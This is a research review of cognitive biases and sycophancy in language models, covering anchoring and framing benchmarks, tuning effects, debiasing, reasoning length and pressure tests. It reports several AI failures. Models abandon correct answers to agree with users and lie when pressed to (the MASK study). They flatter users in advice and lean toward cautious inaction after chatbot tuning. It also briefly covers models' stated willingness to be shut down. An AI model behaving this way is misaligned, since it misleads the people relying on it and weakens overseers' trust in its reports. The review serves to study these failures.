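The average fell by nearly half between the smallest model and the one with 32 billion parameters, but more than doubling the size after that did not lower it further. Individual biases changed by very different amounts. Availability bias almost disappeared. This is the tendency to judge an event likely because an example comes easily to mind, as when a friend's story about an emergency landing makes flying seem more dangerous than driving. Representativeness bias, the tendency to judge by resemblance to a stereotype, was no weaker in the largest model than in the smallest.

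Part of the reason may be how the answers were scored. In one illustration of representativeness, an electrician and a therapist are described only by their clothes: one wears overalls and boots, the other a shirt and dress trousers. Knipper and colleagues count it as biased to pick the smartly dressed person as the therapist, because they consider either person equally likely. But overalls are decent evidence that their wearer is the electrician, and a careful reasoner would use it. In another scenario, Gemma 2-9B chose a casually dressed man with tattoos as the likelier photographer over a man in formal clothes. Appearance is weaker evidence there, but it is still evidence. A more capable model may keep using such clues, and perhaps it should.

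The test for prospect theory has a similar weakness. Its example offers a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so choosing the sure 100 is scored as biased. But a cautious person could choose the sure 100 without breaking any rule of expected utility theory.

A second large benchmark found even less benefit from model size. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built 30,000 tests of 30 biases around 200 decisions a manager might face, and ran them on 20 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each test has two versions that differ only in the element meant to trigger the bias. The model receives them separately and may reason freely before choosing a point on a scale. In the simplest form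 of the score, a model that answers 4 without the trigger and 6 with it gets (6 − 4) / 6, or 0.33.

Malberg and colleagues found every bias they tested in at least some models, but saw no clear general correlation between a model's bias and either its size or its capability. They measured capability by Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Average bias, ignoring the direction of each shift, was 0.37 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among Meta's models, it was 0.35 with 8 billion parameters, 0.41 with 70 billion and 0.37 with 405 billion.

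However, a program that picked answers at random scored 0.54 on this measure, higher than any model. Random answers also shift between the two versions, and because the measure ignores the direction of the shift, it can't distinguish an erratic model from a biased one. Greater capability could therefore make a model both steadier and more biased while barely changing its score. Ignoring direction also loses useful information, since on tests of status quo bias the models on average favoured change, whereas people tend to favour the existing arrangement.

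Anchoring results depend heavily on the question used. GPT-4 gave the rational answer in all 100 attempts at Bini and colleagues' question, which they adapted from the 1974 experiments. On Malberg and colleagues' question, GPT-4o had a score of 0.60, compared with 0.35 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The older question is about a factual percentage that may have appeared in a model's training data, so greater knowledge protects the model from anchoring. Knowledge doesn't help with the newer question, which is about what share of a budget to allocate and has no correct answer.

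On this evidence, greater size and newer training remove errors mainly on questions with a correct answer that a model can know or calculate. The ten belief questions cannot measure further progress because Gemini 1.5 Pro answered them all correctly in 2024. The newest models tested, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, came out in April 2025, so these experiments provide no direct evidence about the leading models of 2026.

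### What pretraining and tuning each contribute

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with tuned versions of the same models to find which stage of training produced a bias. Comparing a developer's new model with its old one cannot show this. One bias it tested for was the certainty effect, which Kahneman and Tversky also identified. Most people prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, yet most also prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. The second pair is the first with every probability multiplied by four, which should not change which option is better.

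The bias score is how much more often a model picks the option people favour with the trigger than without it. A model that picks it 90 per cent of the time with the trigger and 70 per cent without scores 0.20. On the certainty effect, base GPT-3 scored 0.00, a version with instruction tuning scored 0.24, and one that also had reinforcement learning from human feedback scored 0.67. The open model Mistral-7B went from 0.03 to 0.29 after instruction tuning. Belief bias rose in all three model families tested.

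The GPT-3 versions may have differed in other ways that OpenAI did not publish, so the Mistral comparison is the better evidence that tuning caused the rise. A base model can also score low on bias because it isn't responding to the question, including the part meant to trigger the bias. When GPT-3's base version had to choose between products, it picked the last one on the list almost every time, whatever the prices. Some of the increase after tuning may therefore only mean that the model had started responding to the question.

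The same paper makes two small comparisons by capability, and both gave mixed results. The 11-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, scored higher than the 3-billion-parameter version on three measures and lower on two. GPT-4 was less prone than the last GPT-3.5 model to the certainty effect and slightly less prone to belief bias. But it was far more prone to one form of the decoy effect, scoring 0.38 against the earlier model's 0.00. In this form, a shopper choosing between a $130 phone and a better $350 phone comes to favor the $350 one more when a third phone is added that costs $438 and is no better. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics problems may explain the gains in logic. Such training would not obviously help with shopping choices, which have no correct answer to check.

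Their 2025 study tested whether the biases come from pretraining or instruction data by swapping instruction data between OLMo and T5. If the instruction data created the biases, two base models tuned on the same data should end up with similar ones. If pretraining did, each model should keep its own pattern whichever data it received. Scores also varied moderately between random seeds, and some biases nearly vanished under one seed but were strong under another.

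Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 bias scores as coordinates and used the distance between two models to measure how much their biases differed. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. The distances were 1.24 for models with the same instruction data and 1.28 for models with different data, a gap scarcely larger than the one produced by grouping the models at random. The certainty effect followed the same pattern. The OLMo model tuned by its developers scored −0.13 and the tuned T5 scored 0.17, and most of the models tuned on the other's instruction data kept the sign that went with their base.

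The gap between 1.18 and 1.33 is not large, and the two groups overlap. The tuning was also lighter than developers normally use, so the results may understate the effect of instruction data. It trained only a small set of added parameters, using 350,000 examples from a collection of 15 million. The check on Llama2 and Mistral, which other developers had tuned in full, reduces this concern. The two papers are consistent if tuning largely determines how strong a model's biases are, while pretraining has more influence over which biases it has.

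Tuning can also make a bias stronger than it is in people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared chat models with people on moral dilemmas. People tend to prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action, which is called omission bias, and the models showed this preference more strongly. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not, so their advice could flip when the question changed from whether to do something to whether to refrain from it. Comparisons between tuned and untuned models suggest that these biases come from tuning models for use as chatbots. This may be because developers train chatbots to be cautious, and refusing or doing nothing usually looks cautious.

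### Attempts to remove the biases

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction. Bini and colleagues added one sentence that told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. Across the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. Telling the models to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors lowered the share by about 4 points on preference questions and made no clear difference on belief questions.

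More elaborate prompts did not help. On the three questions drawn from prospect theory, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility had no reliable effect. Bini and colleagues also tried a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, followed by an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described. This lowered the share of rational answers by 29 points compared with the single sentence alone. They attribute the drop to information overload. Another possible explanation is that describing in detail how people answer such questions makes those answers more probable in a model trained to predict text, even when the prompt labels them as mistakes.

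Knipper and colleagues' prompts had mixed effects too. Averaged over all models, prompts that gave more detail and explicitly asked for accuracy cut availability bias from 28 to 13 per cent of answers. But prompts that broke the question into specific subtasks raised overattribution (blaming someone's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain) from 33 to 48 per cent. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similarly mixed effects in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all released in 2024. Prompts that warned against bias greatly weakened the models' tendency to choose whichever option came first. But on judgement biases such as anchoring and sunk costs, accuracy was 4.4 points lower with the warning than with a prompt that encouraged the bias.

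Activation steering changes a model's internal state instead of its instructions. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Huang and colleagues ran the models on pairs of otherwise identical prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. They used the differences in activations to calculate a direction associated with the bias, then subtracted some of that direction from the model's activations while it answered new questions. This requires access to the model's internals, which the developers of most leading models do not give to outsiders.

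A simple classifier could use the activations to tell the two kinds of prompt apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. That alone does not prove that the models represent bias itself, since the prompts also differ in wording and the classifier may partly detect the instruction. Steering provides better evidence because it changed the answers, reducing the share of biased responses by 26 to 32 per cent, although most of the bias remained. The directions in Llama and Qwen were almost unrelated, so a correction worked out for one model cannot simply be copied to another. Steering barely lowered Llama's performance on 25 tests of general ability, but steering Qwen against judgement biases lowered its performance by as much as 19 percentage points.

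## Whether longer deliberation removes the biases

Another possible remedy is to give a model more time to think. Dual-process theory, a well-known theory of human bias, predicts that this should work. It divides thought into two systems. System 1 is fast and automatic, and supplies the first answer that comes to mind. System 2 is slow and effortful, and can check and replace that answer. As Huang and colleagues summarise the theory, biases arise mainly when System 1 takes a shortcut and System 2 fails to correct the result. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, System 1 gives 10p, and System 2 can correct this to 5p by doing the algebra.

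Researchers often treat a reasoning model's written thinking as a rough equivalent of System 2. If the comparison holds, a model's biases should shrink as its thinking gets longer. Users can test this because many models have settings that turn thinking off or limit it to a set number of tokens (words or fragments of words).

The prediction has not held up very well in people. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi tasks that tested for anchoring and three other errors. They paid the students nothing, a standard laboratory rate or a very large sum for doing well. The largest payments made the students take 40 per cent longer, but improved their answers only slightly or not at all.

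### Thirty decisions with different amounts of thinking

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested the prediction directly on language models. It used 30 short management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, availability, loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains), confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing project because of what one has already put into it).

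Kraishan tested seven models from four families on each scenario, with and without the trigger for the bias. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 and GPT-5.1 each ran with and without thinking, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was paired with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. Kraishan set thinking limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and collected ten answers for each combination, for a total of 12,350 calls.

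The bias score is

s = k × (average answer with the trigger − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of options on the answer scale and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction expected of people. Suppose a model chooses what share of a budget to allocate, on a scale of 11 options from 0 to 100 per cent. Without an anchor its average choice is option 5.0. When the prompt first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 87 per cent, the average rises to option 6.6. The score is 1.6 / 10, or 0.16, which is about the average that Kraishan found for anchoring.

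The limits were a poor guide to how much the models thought. This table gives the average number of thinking tokens per answer.

| Model | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within its token limits and used far fewer tokens than the larger ones allowed. GPT-5.1 accepts only an effort level, not a token limit, and the service that relayed the requests seems to have converted all three limits to the same level. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the limit, and produced reasoning even when it was zero. Kraishan therefore compared the biases with the number of tokens each model used rather than the number requested.

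The reasoning models were not reliably less biased than their counterparts. Their answers shifted by 0.031 more on average, ignoring direction (95 per cent confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in six (p = .157). The shifts themselves averaged around 0.25 to 0.3, so a large overall benefit from thinking is unlikely on these scenarios. No model's bias reliably shrank as it used more tokens. Kraishan cites one earlier exception, where the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than others but showed no similar gain on other biases.

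An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the anchoring effect in all five scenarios that tested for it, but by an average of only 0.015, less than a tenth of the effect. The average reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057).

These results count against the idea that language models anchor because they stop thinking too early. But five scenarios are a small sample of any bias, and GPT-5.1's extra thinking averaged fewer than 120 tokens, roughly a paragraph. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a model reasons for an hour. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 are also well behind the leading models of December 2026.

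### Biases that run backwards

Of the six biases, only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans. Framing (−0.34), loss aversion (−0.59), confirmation bias (−0.14) and escalation of commitment (−0.07) leaned in the opposite direction in all seven models, and availability was close to zero. With so few scenarios, only the reversal of framing was statistically reliable.

A reversed bias is still a fault, because the model's advice depends on wording just as much as a person's would. For example, a model might favour a medical programme when told how many patients would die, but not when told how many it would save, which is the opposite of the human mistake. The reversal probably doesn't come from merely imitating human choices, since that would produce errors in the same direction as people's. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have pushed the models past neutrality,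 but did not test this.

Loss aversion doesn't fit this description. The benchmark offers a choice between a sure gain and a gamble with even odds of a larger gain or a loss, and the two versions of each scenario differ only in the order of the options. A model that takes the gamble both times can therefore get a large negative score for having a consistent preference. If the choice is between a sure 100 and an even chance of winning 400 or losing 100, the gamble is worth 150 on average, so taking it is sensible.

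There is also some reason to doubt that the other reversals are real. Using the same benchmark, Malberg and colleagues found framing and loss aversion in the human direction on average. Their usual formula subtracts the answer given with the trigger from the answer given without it, while Kraishan's subtracts in the opposite order. If Kraishan used the benchmark's values of k unchanged, the biases that the benchmark scores with its usual formula would come out with the wrong sign. Anchoring might not be affected, because the benchmark's general formula can measure how far each answer lies from a reference point. If that point is a high anchor, moving closer to it is the same as giving a higher answer, and the two formulas agree.

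Kraishan attributes the disagreement to newer models, repeated sampling or the choice of scenarios, and does not discuss the order of subtraction. Until someone checks that order, the reversals are best treated as unconfirmed. The order does not affect the finding that thinking does not reduce bias, because that finding depends on the size of the shifts, not their sign.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

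More thinking can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built a set of tasks to find out when. "Test-time compute" is the computation a model uses while answering, and "inverse scaling" means that performance falls as something that usually improves it is increased. They tested nine reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. In one set-up they asked for different amounts of reasoning, and in the other they set no amount, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

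The simplest task was to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant probabilities or computer code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent when the prompt contained probabilities, and to about 80 per cent when it contained code. Its written reasoning kept returning to the irrelevant details. The other Claude models tested were also vulnerable to distraction.

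OpenAI's models resisted these distractions better, and o3 became more accurate with longer reasoning when the distraction was code. They had more trouble with problems that looked familiar. One question mentions a room of people with a 50.7 per cent chance that two share a birthday, which resembles the well-known birthday problem, but then asks only how many rooms there are, so the answer is one. When Gema and colleagues added distractions that made the birthday problem harder to recognise, o3 did better, which suggests that it had been applying a memorised method instead of reading the question.

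DeepSeek-R1 had the steepest fall. With five distracting statements, its accuracy was 70 per cent on its shortest answers and 30 per cent on its longest. It also lost accuracy on logic puzzles in which the solver works out from a list of clues who has which job or house. When models chose their own length, all three families did worse on these puzzles in their longer answers, which tended to try every possibility and second-guess sound deductions. (The errors of reasoning models also tend to become less consistent as their reasoning gets longer.)

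In a more realistic task, models predicted a student's grade from details such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Hours of study predicted the real grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. The problem largely disappeared when the models were given 8 or 16 examples of students and their grades, presumably because they no longer had to guess which details mattered.

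Gema and colleagues also asked the models how they felt about being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers that expressed willingness fell from 60 to 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72 to 76 per cent for o3. Answers to most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

Ranking answers by length can't show that length causes errors. A model may write more because it is failing to solve the problem, just as students who spend longest on an exam question are often stuck. DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70 to 30 per cent appeared only when answers were ranked by length, not when Gema and colleagues asked for more reasoning. Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting tasks appeared in both set-ups, so it is much better evidence that extra reasoning causes errors.

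### Results on later models

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the ranking by length on other tasks. Without distracting material, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy on two benchmarks and higher accuracy on two. With distracting material added, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and in every model tested, but this comparison also doesn't establish that the length caused the errors.

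Comparing the same model with thinking on and off avoids that problem. *SyntaxBench* (October 2026) did this for tasks that involve individual characters in a text. Given four worked examples, Qwen3.6-27B was right 95 per cent of the time without thinking and 89 per cent with it. Thinking made practically no difference for Gemma4-31B on these tasks.

In some experiments, the effect of longer deliberation depends on model size. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models ignore stray instructions inside a reference text. Thinking made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this, but helped larger ones. The larger models also had a different internal design, so size may not fully explain the difference.

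In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) used more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had 3,600 AI agents choose between two versions of each of six products in an online grocery. When the shop had preselected one version, agents kept it 92 per cent of the time without reasoning and 86 per cent with a lot of reasoning, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When the shop said that one version had the highest customer satisfaction, agents chose it 96 per cent of the time without reasoning and 98 per cent with it.

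Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes what influences an agent but does not make it more robust overall. The weaker effect of preselected options fits dual-process theory, since accepting a preselected option takes no thought. That reduction came mostly from each company's larger model. The agents' response to customer satisfaction is harder to call a failure, because satisfaction is real evidence about a product and the agents' instructions gave no other preference to follow.

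### Why reasoning helps with mathematics and not with these tasks

Reasoning does improve many other answers, sometimes by a lot. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how models solve harder problems when they can use more computation. Kraishan accepts that extra thinking has improved performance in mathematics and coding, and Gema and colleagues saw no decline on standard arithmetic tests. When Halimeh and colleagues asked their six models to count the letters in a word, accuracy rose from 80.3 per cent without reasoning to 99.3 per cent with it.

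Part of the difference is whether the steps to an answer can be put into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on six kinds of task on which people do worse when they think aloud. Models also did worse on three of them when they reasoned step by step. In one, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden pattern and judges whether a new string follows it. GPT-4o was right 87.5 per cent of the time when it answered at once and 64.4 per cent when it reasoned step by step. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The other two tasks were recognising faces and learning categories with arbitrary exceptions. But step-by-step reasoning generally made models better at spotting logical contradictions, probably because they know formal logic and most of the human subjects did not.

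Problems also differ in whether anything in them can expose a wrong answer. Someone who thinks the ball costs 10p can add up the prices and get £1.20 instead of the stated £1.10. A program can fail its tests. But a manager who allocates 66 per cent of a budget after reading the number 87 will find no contradiction however long they check, because 66 per cent is a permissible answer. Like a person in a between-subjects experiment, the model gets no sign that its answer needs correcting.

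Habits that work in mathematics may do harm elsewhere. Gema and colleagues noticed that models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. This is a good strategy for exam questions, which seldom include numbers the solver doesn't need, but a bad one for counting fruit when the prompt also contains irrelevant probabilities.

Finally, extra reasoning helps little when a model's first answer is nearly always right, and each further step is a chance to abandon that answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that this overthinking began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a related finding that the best length of reasoning gets shorter as models become more capable. If this continues, an amount of reasoning that helps today's model could be too much for its successor on the same problem.

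## Agreeing with the user against the facts

A model that gives up a correct answer to agree with a user has been swayed in much the same way as one influenced by an anchor, a number that should not affect the answer. A user's opinion is harder to dismiss, though, because users are sometimes right. Early measurements suggested that this form of sycophancy would get worse as models grew. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic asked models about politics, philosophy and AI research after introducing a user with known views. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, repeated the user's view more often, and training on human approval did not remove the tendency.

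*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in Google's PaLM models. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8 per cent between the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions, and by another 10 per cent at 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised it further. The tuned models also endorsed false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when the user claimed to believe them. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest model rejected such sums almost every time.

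These results are now mainly of historical interest. The opinion questions had no correct answers, and Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may simply have been better at working out which option matched the user's views. The larger models stopped endorsing false sums after extra training on examples where the user's opinion had no bearing on the truth. The same training lowered agreement on the opinion questions by only 5 to 10 per cent.

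### What human raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated whether human feedback causes sycophancy. They first tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised for correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

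"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworker's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer they preferred. Crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability that they would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points.

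A six-point lean is small, but in the formula that Shapira and colleagues analysed, hard optimisation (β = 10) would raise the rate at which a model agrees with mistaken users from 30 per cent to 83 per cent. The effects of optimisation in practice are more mixed. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced two forms. Some sycophancy was present before the reinforcement learning began.

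Sharma and colleagues also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They erred because they couldn't tell which answer was right, not because they were flattered, since they did not hold the misconceptions themselves. If models learn to argue better than raters can check, this problem should grow with capability.

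Later data suggest that raters prefer agreement less strongly and less consistently than this account implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three collections of human ratings. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5 per cent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 per cent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from five countries. The gap was often largest when the user was right. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. How much flattery a model learns from ratings therefore depends on who the raters are and what topics they rate.

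### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

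The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

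The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, namely whether people liked the answers. The episode also shows that changing a model's later training can make it much more sycophantic, even if its size stays the same.

### When pressure changes an answer

A count of how often a model gives in mixes up two things: how strongly it preferred the right answer to begin with, and how far the pressure moved it. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separate them. In June 2026 they reported tests on 56 open-weight models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered a true answer and a plausible false one. The truth margin is

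log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

when the prompt contains no pressure. The push is the amount by which pressure towards the false answer lowers this margin. The answer flips when the push is larger than the margin.

Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 90 per cent and the false one 10 per cent. Its truth margin is log 9, or about 2.2. A user who mildly favours the false answer might push the margin down by 1.5, to 0.7, which still leaves the true answer at 67 per cent. A push of 3 takes the margin to −0.8 and the probability to 31 per cent, so the answer flips. A second model starts at 99.9 per cent, a margin of 6.9, and a push of 5 leaves it at 87 per cent. The second model's margin moved further than the first's, but a test that counted only flips would rate the second model as more resistant.

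De Marez and colleagues kept only questions on which a model favoured the truth under a neutral prompt and produced the right answer unaided at least once in 20 attempts. They then applied 13 manipulations, eight of which endorsed the false answer.

| Pressure towards the false answer | Share of answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses it | 0.55 |
| A random person vouches for it | 0.46 |
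| The user offers a reward for it | 0.33 |
| Most people are said to believe it | 0.21 |
| The user believes it, from "very unsure" to "very sure" | 0.17, 0.24, 0.34, 0.47 |

The other five added social context, such as the user claiming to be a professor, without endorsing an answer. Fewer than 1 per cent of answers flipped in these cases, so the models were responding to the endorsement and not to the user's status alone.

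Deferring to an expert is not always a mistake, and a model that only narrowly preferred the truth might reasonably do it. But most of these questions were not close calls. On the median question, the model had answered correctly in 19 of its 20 unaided attempts. It is also odd that a random stranger was more than twice as persuasive as majority opinion. (The majority here is only a sentence in the prompt, unlike the visible choices of other AI agents.)

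### Why size protects some models and not others

De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models of the same family and size, using the manipulation that worked best on each model. The tuned model was more robust in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen3-14B. Among models below 7 billion parameters, the typical increase in flip rate from tuning was 42 percentage points, while the typical decrease was only 9.

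The decomposition explains most of this difference. From the smallest to the largest model in a family, the truth margin typically grew by 7.7 among tuned models and by 2.9 among base models. The push became slightly weaker in larger tuned models and slightly stronger in larger base models. The smallest tuned models had the worst combination because tuning made them respond more strongly to pressure but added little to their margins. For example, with invented numbers, if tuning raises a small model's margin from 2 to 3 and the push from 1.5 to 4, the push now exceeds the margin and the answer flips. If tuning raises a large model's margin from 4 to 12 and the push from 2 to 5, the margin exceeds the push by more than before, so the answer is safer.

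Large tuned models therefore resist pressure mainly because they are more confident in the correct answer. Tuning did not make models detectably harder to sway relative to the spread of each model's own margins. This confidence protects a model only on questions where it already favors the correct answer. De Marez and colleagues also warn that training a model to be less overconfident could shrink its margins and make it easier to sway.

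Results from larger commercial models fit this explanation. In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni added a false claim from a supposed expert to 1,302 multiple-choice questions. Qwen 2.5-1.5B adopted the false answer 94 per cent of the time, the 7-billion-parameter version 69 per cent and the 14-billion one 36 per cent. GPT-4 did so 80 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 10 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 11 per cent and GPT-5, released in August 2025, 4 per cent. On 100 harder questions that required written answers, GPT-5 adopted the false answer 14 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 27 per cent. We would expect these higher rates if the models' margins were smaller on harder questions, although the change in format may also have mattered.

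Holding a correct answer firmly protects a model less once a conversation is under way. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. When the sentence "I think the answer is B" came before the question, the tuned models switched to the wrong answer on 12 to 52 per cent of the questions they would otherwise have got right. When the user sent the same sentence after the model had answered, they switched on 61 to 100 per cent. The tuned versions of OLMo-2 gave up all the answers they had held most firmly. Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up about a quarter of its firmest answers, so tuning does not have to produce this result.

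Yao and colleagues conclude that sycophancy covers two behaviours with different origins. The first is moving towards a claim in the prompt. Base models already do this, and they move further when the claim comes from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Part of this shift occurs without deference, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. The second is giving up an answer because the user objects, which base models largely don't do until they are tuned. This distinction helps explain why Perez and Wei found sycophancy in models without human feedback, while Sharma and colleagues traced it to human feedback. The conversational tests used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, so they are weak evidence of how a leading model responds to an objection.

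### Knowing the truth and saying it

A model can also know the truth and say something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates accuracy, whether a model's belief is true, from honesty, whether the model states that belief under pressure. Suppose that when asked neutrally, a model says a product failed its safety test, but when its instructions give it a reason to say otherwise, it tells a customer the product passed. The model is accurate but dishonest. If it had wrongly believed that the product passed, telling the customer so would have been honest but inaccurate.

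Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that most leading models of early 2025 scored well on tests of truthfulness yet often lied when pressed to. This is consistent with the finding that size helps protect large tuned models against agreeing with a user's wrong answer. A user who insists on a wrong answer challenges the model's belief, and a firmer belief helps the model resist. An incentive to deceive changes what the model says without changing its belief, so there is no obvious reason for more knowledge to help. Directly adjusting the models' internal representations did improve honesty.

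### Flattery without an answer key

Users sometimes ask a model for a judgement rather than a fact it could know, such as whether they were right to skip a friend's wedding. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied advice of this kind from 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. In every post chosen, the verdict had gone against the writer, yet on average the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. That figure probably overstates flattery somewhat, because any disagreement with these verdicts counts as siding with the writer, and individual readers disagree with them too.

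Two experiments with 1,604 people tested the effects of such advice. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model for eight rounds. Those who received sycophantic replies rated themselves as more in the right, by 2 points on a 7-point scale in the imagined conflicts and 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28 per cent in the imagined conflicts and 10 per cent in the real ones. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, and they trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

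The study compared the flattering model with one that did not take the user's side, so some of the difference may come from the second model talking people out of their position. Participants also reported what they intended to do, not what they later did. Even so, their preference for the flattering model is a problem for developers, because ratings from such users would reward the advice that made them less willing to make amends.

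Most of these tests give the model no history with the user, but many assistants now remember their users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and asked models for personal advice with and without that history. A summary of the user, like those that memory features produce, raised agreement by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even after a synthetic conversation unrelated to the user, so the length of the context alone may explain part of the effect in some models.

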